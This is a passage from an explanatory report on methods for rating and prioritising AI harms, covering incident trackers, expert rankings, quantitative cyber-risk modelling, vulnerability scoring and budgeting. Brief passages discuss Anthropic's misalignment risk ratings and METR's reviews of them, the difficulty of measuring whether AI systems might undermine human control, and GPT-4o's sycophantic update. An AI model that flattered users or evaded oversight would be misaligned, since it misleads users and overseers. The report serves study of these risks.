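MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies past incidents from the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the Tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

A language model rates the incidents. In the version Mylius described in April 2025, it worked in two steps. The model first summarised the reports on an incident, listed the harms and assigned the incident to a class of risk. It then rated the severity of each harm in a separate request that included only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The model also gave a short reason for each decision, so people could trace its mistakes.

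The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels. Ten match those in the Delphi study, and the other three are psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The Tracker can therefore record the kind of harm that overreliance causes, if someone reports a case. Averages can be misleading because "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that kind.

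There is still little evidence that the ratings are accurate. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. Differences were more common for kinds of harm without clear numbers, which would include unequal treatment and toxic content. The taxonomy page now says that the tool agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. But the Tracker's main page still says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

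Matching the level of agreement between people is also a modest achievement when that level is low, as it was among DisaBench's annotators on the severity of individual prompts. Even perfect agreement would only show that the model reads the reports as a person would. If a newspaper got the number of victims wrong, the model and the person would both repeat the error.

### Why the two rankings differ

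A breakdown from the AI Incident Database covers an earlier set of 988 incidents that the same tool classified. Discrimination and toxicity account for 219 of them (22%), behind malicious use (283) and system failures (261). Unfair discrimination makes up 115 of the 219, and toxic content and unequal performance make up the other 104.

Subtracting the published counts from their totals also gives limits for some of the risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe:

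| Risk | Place in the Delphi study | Incidents out of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Top five | At most 8 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Top five | About 6 |
| Competitive dynamics and centralisation of power | Both in the top five | At most 40 together |
| False information | Top five | 105 |
| Unfair discrimination | Below the top five | 115 |

These shares may have changed as the Tracker grew to 1,600 incidents, particularly for cyberattacks. But much of the difference comes from the methods. The Delphi experts estimated what might happen by 2030, including unprecedented disasters, while the Tracker includes only incidents that somebody has noticed and reported. A class of risk with only six recorded incidents could therefore still be the most dangerous on the list.

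Some harms are also more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot's racist insult is easy to screenshot and share, but a gap in shortlisting rates is visible only to someone with data on thousands of applicants. If a journalist did expose the telephone company's dialect problem, the 6,000 extra failures a quarter might count as a single incident.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. Environmental damage is the clearest case, because no single chatbot request uses enough electricity to count as an incident. The Tracker rates only one incident above negligible for direct environmental damage, yet the Delphi experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

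Trends in the Tracker are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, and Atherton later reported 148 for the following three months. But the date of entry is often not the date of the event, so the rise does not show that AI did a third more harm. The Tracker's ratings for toxic content have also become more severe over seven years. That could mean that the content got worse, or that news outlets stopped covering mildly offensive chatbots.

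Governments could reasonably use the Delphi study to decide which dangers need research or emergency plans before there are any incidents to count. The experts' written reasons may be more useful than their ranking, since officials can check an argument about how a harm would occur. In quantitative risk modelling, researchers go further by asking experts about each step leading to a harm.

A company would usually learn more from the Tracker. If the telephone company looked up incidents with other customer-service chatbots, it might find a failure missing from its own list of four, or a realistic case to use in its tests. It could not tell how likely that failure was, because the Tracker does not record how many conversations went well. Sampling its own conversations would be a better way to estimate that, and would also let the company measure the gap between dialect speakers and everyone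 else.

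## Estimating AI risk in numbers instead of levels

MIT's experts gave one set of probabilities for each whole class of risk. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead breaks a risk into steps, has experts estimate each step, and calculates the expected harm in dollars a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and a companion study applies it to cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, counts both among the "small number of research publications" that the field has to build on.

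### From a scenario to dollars a year

The researchers first choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a kind of attack, such as a criminal gang encrypting a small company's files for ransom. Existing lists of attackers, targets and attacks give 560 combinations, so the researchers keep a few that are plausible, common in the past or likely to change with AI.

They then split the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The product is the expected harm per year. For some imaginary ransomware gangs, it might look like this:

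| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $50.4 million |

AI adds $30.4 million a year to the expected harm. With AI, the gangs make 1.8 times as many attempts (360 instead of 200) and each attempt is 1.4 times as likely to succeed, so the expected harm is 2.52 times as large.

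A gang has to get through every stage of the attack, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage. Without AI, perhaps 50% of attempts get into the network, 40% of those reach the important files, and 25% of those encrypt them before anyone notices, so 5% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the first two figures to 56% and 50%, the result is 7%. The third stage is now the main obstacle, and a model that raised its figure from 25% to 50% would double the chance of success to 14%. A defender can tell from these estimates which stage to protect, but could not tell from a severity level.

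The researchers base the figures without AI on past cases and published statistics, and an expert reviews the figures. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one person.

Nobody can look up how much a new model will help attackers, so the researchers start from its benchmark scores. They show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely the gang would be to succeed at a given stage if this were the hardest task its AI model could reliably solve. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss and revise their answers.

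This links benchmark scores to risk, so the researchers can estimate a new model's risk without asking the experts again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports an earlier trial with 11 experts that covered a single step, in which criminals develop and deploy malware. The chance of success was 25% without AI, and the models of the time might have raised it by 5–10%.

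### Combining the ranges

Multiplying everybody's best guesses would give the wrong answer, because a best guess is the most likely value, which differs from the average when the range is lopsided. For quantities such as damage, the researchers use a distribution with a mean of (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If an attack most likely does $2 million of damage but could do from $0.5 million to $12 million, the mean is about $3.4 million. Using this mean instead of the best guess raises the gangs' expected harm with AI from $50.4 million to about $86 million.

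The researchers therefore run a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, which can support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

That claim is about the average year. The simulation does not model how good and bad years differ, and Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates the total when a few enormous events cause most of the damage. More data may not solve this problem. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) estimated the cost of AI agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions. Two different curves fit the data well, but with 10,000 times as many sessions, the mistakes in the costliest session would typically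 cost about $10,000 according to one curve and $760,000 according to the other.

The method also ignores some connections between factors. If attacks became more likely to succeed, more gangs would probably attempt them. At a 15% chance of success, 60 gangs would cause $108 million of damage a year, but 90 gangs would cause $162 million.

### Decisions that survive a wide range

Suppose the experts can only say that the chance of success with AI is between 3% and 15%. The harm that AI adds is then anywhere from $1.6 million to $88 million a year. That sounds too vague to use, but some decisions come out the same at both ends:

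| Question | At 3% | At 7% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a safeguard that halves the added harm worth $500,000 a year? | Yes (saves $0.8 million) | Yes (saves $15.2 million) | Yes (saves $44 million) |
| Is the same safeguard worth $10 million a year? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does total harm stay under a limit of $100 million a year? | Yes ($21.6 million) | Yes ($50.4 million) | No ($108 million) |

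The cheap safeguard is worth buying without further research. The expensive one pays for itself only if the chance of success is above about 5.6%, so a company should try to find out whether it is before buying that safeguard. The decision is the same whether the chance is 10% or 15%, but the difference could affect whether the total exceeds the limit.

Rankings can also stay the same across the whole range. Another danger that adds at least $100 million a year would always rank above these gangs, whereas one that adds $20–40 million could rank above or below them.

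### Nine models of cyberattacks

In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind, covering attacks from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They compared a world without AI with two others. In one, attackers had the best AI models of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In the other, attackers had an AI model that could solve practically everything in both.

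Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part each had to give about 50 estimates per round. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the 2025 models than without AI, and higher still with the hypothetical model. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all scenarios. The 2025 models made the biggest relative difference to amateur phishing. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the result depends on guessing how well a model writes phishing emails from how well it hacks.

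Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall is unrelated to AI, because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which lowers the mean. For the imaginary gangs, narrowing the damage range from between $0.5 million and $12 million to between $1 million and $3 million would cut the mean from $3.4 million to $2 million, even with the same best guess.

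Human and simulated experts both estimated AI's effect on ransomware attacks against small companies. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. A few extreme values also raised the mean of the humans' results above the middle half of the distribution. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates of AI's effect, which may be too low.

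Some of the human answers were odd as well. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value for attackers without it. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however difficult.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They assume that attackers can use a model's full capabilities, so their results don't measure how much a developer's safeguards help. The 2025 models are also out of date. OpenAI has since rated its model Astra critical for cyberattacks, so today's risk may be closer to the estimates for the hypothetical model.

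### Numbers in developers' safety frameworks

US civil aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI developers' safety frameworks typically contain no such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

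Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, so companies cannot fill this gap just by copying each other.

Under the criteria, a company should define the most risk it will accept as a probability and severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a measurable limit, a company cannot show which risks exceed its limit by the most, so outsiders cannot check whether it is working on the right one first.

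These percentages measure written commitments, not safety. A company could behave well without writing much down, or promise a lot and do little. Several of the evaluators also helped develop SaferAI's quantitative method, which helps explain why their criteria favour numbers. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### What "low" told readers about Anthropic's models

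Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and gives its conclusions in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, as "very low". In an April report on its model Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen without changing level. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the rating for misalignment was "low". Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

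The reasoning behind the August rating looks much like a quantitative model. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic expresses the risk as a sum of several products but rates most of the terms in words. For known kinds of misalignment, it rates one of three terms high, because it has seen examples, and the other two low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses phrases such as "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely" for its main claims.

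Probabilities are hard to multiply when they are given as words. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 20%, the product of two "low" probabilities can be anything from 0.01% to 4%, a 400-fold range. Anthropic's staff may have had a much narrower range in mind, but readers can't tell that from the word.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.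 Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

A reader who saw only the word "low" would miss most of this. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the next model could make the rating out of date. If it is low because the safeguards work, the rating might last longer. If the methods could miss a higher risk, "low" partly means that nobody has found a problem.

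METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on AI that automates research, show a similar gap. In May, METR (2026) agreed with a "very low" risk rating for the February models, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small survey as a no. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

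Replacing "low" with a single number such as "0.5%" would not have solved these problems, because readers still could not have seen why the risk was small. A range for each step would have been more informative, because readers could have seen how much of the estimate depended on the models' limited abilities and how much on monitoring.

### The dispute over false precision

One objection to such estimates is that they look more exact than they are. A figure of $50.4 million may be the product of four guesses, but executives may treat it as a fact if they see it on a slide without its range. A company could also choose experts or benchmarks that put its estimate just under a limit. The cyber study gives some support to the objection, because the choice between human and simulated experts could change the estimated increase more than tenfold.

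There is even less evidence about the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put confident bounds on the risk even for the next few months. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first.

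The usual reply is that levels rest on the same guesses but leave them unstated. Someone who rates the gangs "medium" has also assumed something about how many there are and how often they succeed. Two colleagues who both say "medium" may disagree about every factor without knowing it. Murray and colleagues add that "significantly more damage" is much harder to prove wrong than "ten times as much damage". If a model predicts a tenfold increase and consistent yearly statistics show none, researchers know they have to revise it. Cotra similarly complains that developers' current claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

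This reply is persuasive for common crimes such as ransomware, although victims often keep attacks secret and criminals rarely publish their failures. It is weaker for rare catastrophes. The chance of ten years passing without a disaster is 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99% if the yearly risk is 0.1%. A quiet decade would therefore hardly help anyone decide between the two estimates, even though one is ten times as large.

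A reasonable compromise is to use numbers but no more digits than the evidence supports. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to use bands that each span orders of magnitude, with defined odds for each likelihood level. A band such as "between 0.1% and 1% a year" is still a guess, but readers know what it means and cannot mistake it for a measurement. For the gangs, it would be more honest to write "about $50 million, possibly $20–110 million" than "$50.4 million".

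### Toxicity and bias

Murray and colleagues designed the method for risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They do not claim it works for diffuse harms that build up through long chains of effects, such as job losses. For toxic and biased output, companies can often measure the frequency but struggle to put a price on the harm.

The telephone company's chatbot insults customers about 2,000 times a year. The total harm is $2,000 a year if each insult does $1 of harm and $200,000 if each does $100. Recording more conversations would not narrow that range. No later event could prove either dollar value wrong, whereas crime statistics could disprove a forecast of ransomware losses. The cyber study avoided this problem by counting only economic damage, although attacks can also cause psychological harm or deaths.

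Adding up dollars can even hide bias. The CV screener described earlier kept about 150 people from group B off the shortlist. If one in ten of them would have been hired, group B lost about 15 jobs. If the company still hired the same number of people in total, those jobs went to people from group A. Their gains roughly cancel out group B's losses, so a model that only adds up money would show almost no harm.

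The company can still use most of the method if it skips the final conversion into dollars. The chatbot fails dialect speakers an extra 6,000 times a quarter, or 24,000 times a year. If each extra failure wastes half an hour and one in twenty leads to a missed payment, the result is 12,000 lost hours and 1,200 missed payments a year. The company could check both assumptions by following up with a sample of customers instead of asking experts to guess.

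The comparison with a world without AI is useful here too. The CV screener's shortlisting rates for the two groups were 15 percentage points apart. If human recruiters had a gap of 10 points on similar applications, the screener widened it by 5 points, or 50 people for every 1,000 applicants from group B. If the recruiters' gap was 20 points, the screener reduced the unfairness but did not eliminate it.

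## From a ranking to a budget

Once a company has estimated a harm, in dollars or in lost places on a shortlist, it still has to decide how much to spend on it. Most of the schemes described so far serve other decisions:

| Scheme | What the score helps decide |
|---|---|
| Australia's risk table | How closely officials examine a project |
| UK toolkit | Which risks a department treats or accepts |
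| Microsoft's severity levels | Which security flaws staff fix first, and what outside finders earn |
| Meta's severity classes | Which violations software looks for without waiting for a user's report |
| OpenAI's "high" and "critical" | Which safeguards a model needs before release or during development |
| AIVSS and Cyber Jailbreak Severity | How urgently a company responds to a flaw or a jailbreak |
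| MIT's expert ranking | Which dangers deserve research or emergency plans |
| SaferAI's estimates | Whether a risk exceeds a limit, or a safeguard is worth its price |

Only SaferAI's method produces a figure that a company can compare with a price. Of the others, only Cyber Jailbreak Severity accounts for how hard a problem is to fix, and it lets an assessor raise the severity level if there is no quick fix. That makes sense for a warning, because the danger will last longer. In a budget, difficulty usually lowers a problem's priority, because each week of engineers' work removes less of the harm.

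### The largest risk and the next dollar

*Marginal risk reduction* is the expected harm that the next unit of money, staff time or computing power removes. It can put risks in a very different order from their size:

| Risk | Expected harm per year | Harm that the first $10,000 removes |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| B | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| C | $20,000 | $15,000 |

With $20,000 to spend, a company that works down the ranking funds A and B and removes $30,000 of harm a year. If it funds B and C instead, it removes $35,000. A is still the largest risk, but the company has no cheap way to reduce it.

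The figures change as the money is spent. The first $10,000 for B probably pays for the easiest repairs, so another $10,000 might remove only $5,000 more. A third $10,000 should then go to A.

Ranking the fixes by harm removed per dollar is better than ranking the risks by size, but it can fail when a fix is expensive and the company cannot buy part of it. Suppose rebuilding part of the system for $50,000 would remove $90,000 of A's harm. That is $1.80 per dollar, less than the $2 per dollar from B's fix. If a company with $50,000 bought B's fix first, it could no longer afford the rebuild, and the smaller fixes would remove about $50,000 of harm in total. So the company should spend all of a $50,000 budget on A, even though it should spend none of a $20,000 budget there.

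Staff time works the same way. The telephone company's filter would take one week of work and stop nearly 500 insults a quarter. Closing half of the dialect gap would take 52 weeks and prevent 3,000 failures, or about 58 for each week of work. The filter should come first unless failing to solve a customer's problem is more than about nine times as bad as an insult. That could well be the case if some of the customers whose problems go unsolved miss a payment.

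### When fixes overlap

Some fixes reduce several risks at once. Suppose the company could spend its $20,000 on passing difficult conversations to a human, which would remove $15,000 of A's harm, $12,000 of B's and $10,000 of C's. That totals $37,000, more than any two of the separate fixes would remove. But for B alone, the handover costs twice as much as B's own fix and removes less harm. If a different team looks after each risk, perhaps none of them will ask for the handover.

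Overlap can also make a fix less valuable. If B's own fix halves whatever harm is left, it removes $20,000 when done alone but only $14,000 after the handover.

*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) compares two common rules for choosing among such measures. One is to choose the set with the greatest total benefit. The other is to give each measure a priority and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Cox points out that the rules conflict when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated, as they often are.

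For example, a company might be able to afford only two of three measures that cost the same. Two of them are filters that rely on the same language model to recognise attacks, and there is a 50% chance that attackers find a way around that model. Each filter removes $20,000 of harm if attackers fail and nothing if they succeed, an average of $10,000. The third measure limits what the chatbot can look up. It removes $18,000 of harm if attackers get past the filters and nothing otherwise, an average of $9,000.

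The two filters rank highest when each measure is scored separately. Together they have a 50% chance of removing $40,000 and a 50% chance of removing nothing. One filter plus the limit on look-ups removes at least $18,000 in either case. This combination removes slightly less on average, $19,000 compared with $20,000, but a company that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome should prefer it. Separate scores can't reflect this advantage because it comes from combining the two measures.

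### Paying to find out

Sometimes the best thing to buy is information. Suppose A's $10,000 fix has a one-in-four chance of removing $40,000 of harm and otherwise removes nothing, which gives the average of $10,000 in the table. A trial would show whether the fix works.

If the trial fails, the company funds B and C as before and removes $35,000. If it succeeds, the company funds A and B and removes $60,000. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is $41,250, so the trial is worth up to $6,250 on the first year's savings alone.

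By contrast, a study that measured A's total harm more exactly might make the ranking more accurate, but it would not change how the company should spend its money unless it also changed the estimate of how much harm the fix removes.

### How weights pick the winner

Many teams rank problems on several criteria and combine the scores using weights. Here a testing team scores two findings from 1 to 5 on severity, on reach (how many people the problem could affect) and on repeatability (how reliably it happens again):

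| Finding | Severity | Reach | Repeatability | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

X might be dangerous chemical instructions that one tester obtained once, and Y might be an insult that thousands of users get. Y ranks first when the three criteria have equal weights, but X ranks first when severity gets 80% of the weight. If the other two criteria split the rest equally, X overtakes Y once severity's weight passes about 54%. The team can't determine from the findings whether severity should get 50% or 60%.

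eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) makes the general point that both scores and weights can be highly subjective. Equal weights, as in the AIVSS formula, are a choice too.

The size of the step between levels matters as much as the weights. X is three levels higher than Y on severity, so if each level is ten times as bad as the one before, a single case of X is 1,000 times as bad as a case of Y. Y is seven levels higher on reach and repeatability combined. If each of those levels means twice as many cases, Y happens 128 times as often as X, and X does more harm overall. If each means ten times as many, Y happens ten million times as often and does far more harm.

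A team can agree on its weights before it sees the findings, which at least prevents anyone from choosing weights to favour a pet project. It can then try other reasonable weights. If two findings change order, the team should estimate the harm from each directly instead of arguing about small differences in their scores.

### What happened when security teams ranked flaws

Software security provides the best field evidence on ranking, because researchers can check afterwards which flaws attackers exploited. They can compare CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which comes from the same organisation. Each day, EPSS updates its estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that EPSS draws on details such as the flaw's age, online mentions and published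 exploit code. EPSS does not estimate the damage or account for an organisation's own defences.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compares repair rules by effort (the number of flaws a team repairs), coverage (the share of all exploited flaws it repairs) and efficiency (the share of its repairs that fix exploited flaws). If attackers exploit 50 out of 1,000 flaws, and a team repairs 100 flaws including 20 of those 50, its coverage is 40% and its efficiency is 20%. In the 2019 data, repairing only flaws with the maximum CVSS score took 432 repairs to reach 14.9% coverage. An early version of EPSS reached the same coverage with 61 repairs.

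Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, compared later versions at about the same level of effort:

| Repair rule | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, version 2 | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS, version 3 | 90.4% | 24.1% |

Repairing every flaw that CVSS rates high or critical covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws, but meant repairing 58.1% of all published flaws, or about 110,000. With version 3 of EPSS, a team could get the same coverage by repairing 7.3%, or fewer than 14,000.

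Those results come from people who developed EPSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a harder test in *Ties at the Top* (2026). They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, chose the top 5% by each system, and counted how many of those flaws CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to its list of exploited flaws within the next 180 days. They left out flaws that were already on the list, which excluded the easiest cases.

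| Flaws published | Number chosen by each system | Later exploited | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in the first period, so both systems beat chance, EPSS by a wide margin. The second period had too few exploited flaws to tell which system did better. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list.

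The study also found range compression in a realistic repair queue. In the 2025 data, 3,743 flaws were tied with a CVSS score of 9.8, and the budget covered only 1,678 of them, which made up 87% of the CVSS list. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by publication date, so the date determined most of the list. Breaking the ties in other ways would have caught between three and nine exploited flaws in 2025, and between one and five in early 2026. EPSS scores are much finer, so ties did not affect its results.

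One flaw from December 2025 shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both systems put it in the top 5%. By day 30, an assessment from another provider had lowered the CVSS score to 8.8, which removed the flaw from the CVSS list. Its EPSS probability had meanwhile risen to 64%. In March 2026, CISA listed it as exploited.

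Even perfect predictions of exploitation would not be enough to set a budget. A 60% chance of an attack that costs $10,000 is an expected loss of $6,000, while a 2% chance of one that costs $5 million is an expected loss of $100,000. Ranking by EPSS alone would put the smaller expected loss first. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that defenders often combine CVSS for severity with EPSS for likelihood. But multiplying the two would not give an expected loss, because a CVSS score is not an amount of damage.

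### Decision trees instead of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision about what action to take instead of a number, and the questions it uses depend on who is deciding. A software vendor considers how a flaw affects its customers and how mature the exploits are, while a company that runs the software considers its own exposure and the effect on its business.

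CISA's directive of June 2026 works in a similar way. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, lists its four questions:

- Can attackers reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list of exploited ones?
- Can attackers fully automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or full control?

The answers set the deadline. In the worst case, a US federal agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already broken in.

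A tree like this never treats a level as an amount, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which answer to challenge. But it is harder to test than EPSS, because it produces a deadline, not a forecast that can be checked against what happens. It also does not limit how many flaws get the shortest deadline. An agency that has 30 flaws due in three days and can repair only ten still needs a way to choose among them.

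### More findings than repairs

The number of security flaws has grown far faster than the staff who repair them. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, and says AI helped researchers find most of them (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). According to Cornelißen, attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, or 1,363, and that share has stayed steady. A team that chose flaws at random would make about 70 unnecessary repairs for each useful one.

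The 1.4% needs careful interpretation. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue official flaw identifiers. This raises the number of published flaws without any change in what attackers do. Also, if the total doubles and the share holds steady, about twice as many flaws are exploited. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google finding that exploitation grew by almost 100%.

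Defenders also have less time. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, candidate flaws have been found faster than they have been reported and patched. Since April 2026 the company has used its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, many of them in projects with few paid staff. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of these to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 that they had patched (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a stricter count from VulnCheck, with 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

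VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total rose by nearly 12,000 in two months while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject. Maintainers have also had little time to patch the flaws reported recently. But on either count, they had fixed only a small fraction of what Anthropic reported.

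Anthropic calls human checking of the findings "the rate limiting step". Suppose a project receives 30 reports a week, can check 20 and can repair five. An extra developer would increase the number of repairs, but a scanner that raised the number of reports to 60 would not. A better ranking would also help if it got the five worst flaws to the developers first.

Inflated severity levels make that harder. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those levels to 51.3%. A rating that marks nine findings in ten as urgent hardly helps to rank them. Of 34 Anthropic reports on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

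Curl has since changed how it uses severity. Since 26 October 2026, it has taken reports of low and medium flaws in public, where more volunteers can help, and kept its private channel for high and critical ones. More than 90% of earlier reports were below high severity, so the change should free a lot of the security team's time. But attackers can also read about the minor flaws, which is acceptable only if the severity levels are mostly right.

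### What carries over to toxicity and bias

A company could copy the test that Martinuz and Ceravolo ran. It would take last year's reports about its chatbot, hide what happened next, and choose the top 5% twice, once by severity level and once by a forecast of how many users each problem would affect. It would then compare how much of the year's recorded harm each list would have caught. If most of the reports had the same severity level, the severity ranking would have a tie like the one at 9.8.

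Capacity also matters when setting a budget. A company with 10,000 unread reports of offensive answers gains little from a tool that collects more of them.

But nobody keeps a list of exploited biases, and people seldom notice a gap between groups unless they look for it. Measuring whether a repair has worked therefore requires regular sampling by group.

Fixing one problem in a model is also more likely to cause others than patching software, which normally leaves the rest of the program alone. Retraining a model to stop insults, for example, could make it refuse more harmless questions, perhaps mostly from speakers of one dialect. GPT-4o's sycophantic update came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. A company therefore has to measure how a fix affects every harm it tracks, and subtract any new harm from the harm the fix removes.

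The security results are most useful for problems such as insults, which are frequent and easy to count, and which recur quickly when a fix fails. They are much less useful for discrimination, and almost useless for disasters that have never happened.

### What AI companies reveal about their spending

Outsiders can rarely tell whether AI companies allocate resources according to their risk rankings, and the best-known public promise gives reason for caution. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team responsible for this research never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly rejected its requests for more computing power. OpenAI had dissolved the team earlier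 that month, after both of its leaders left.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based on the company's computing power in 2023. If that computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is 2% of the new total.

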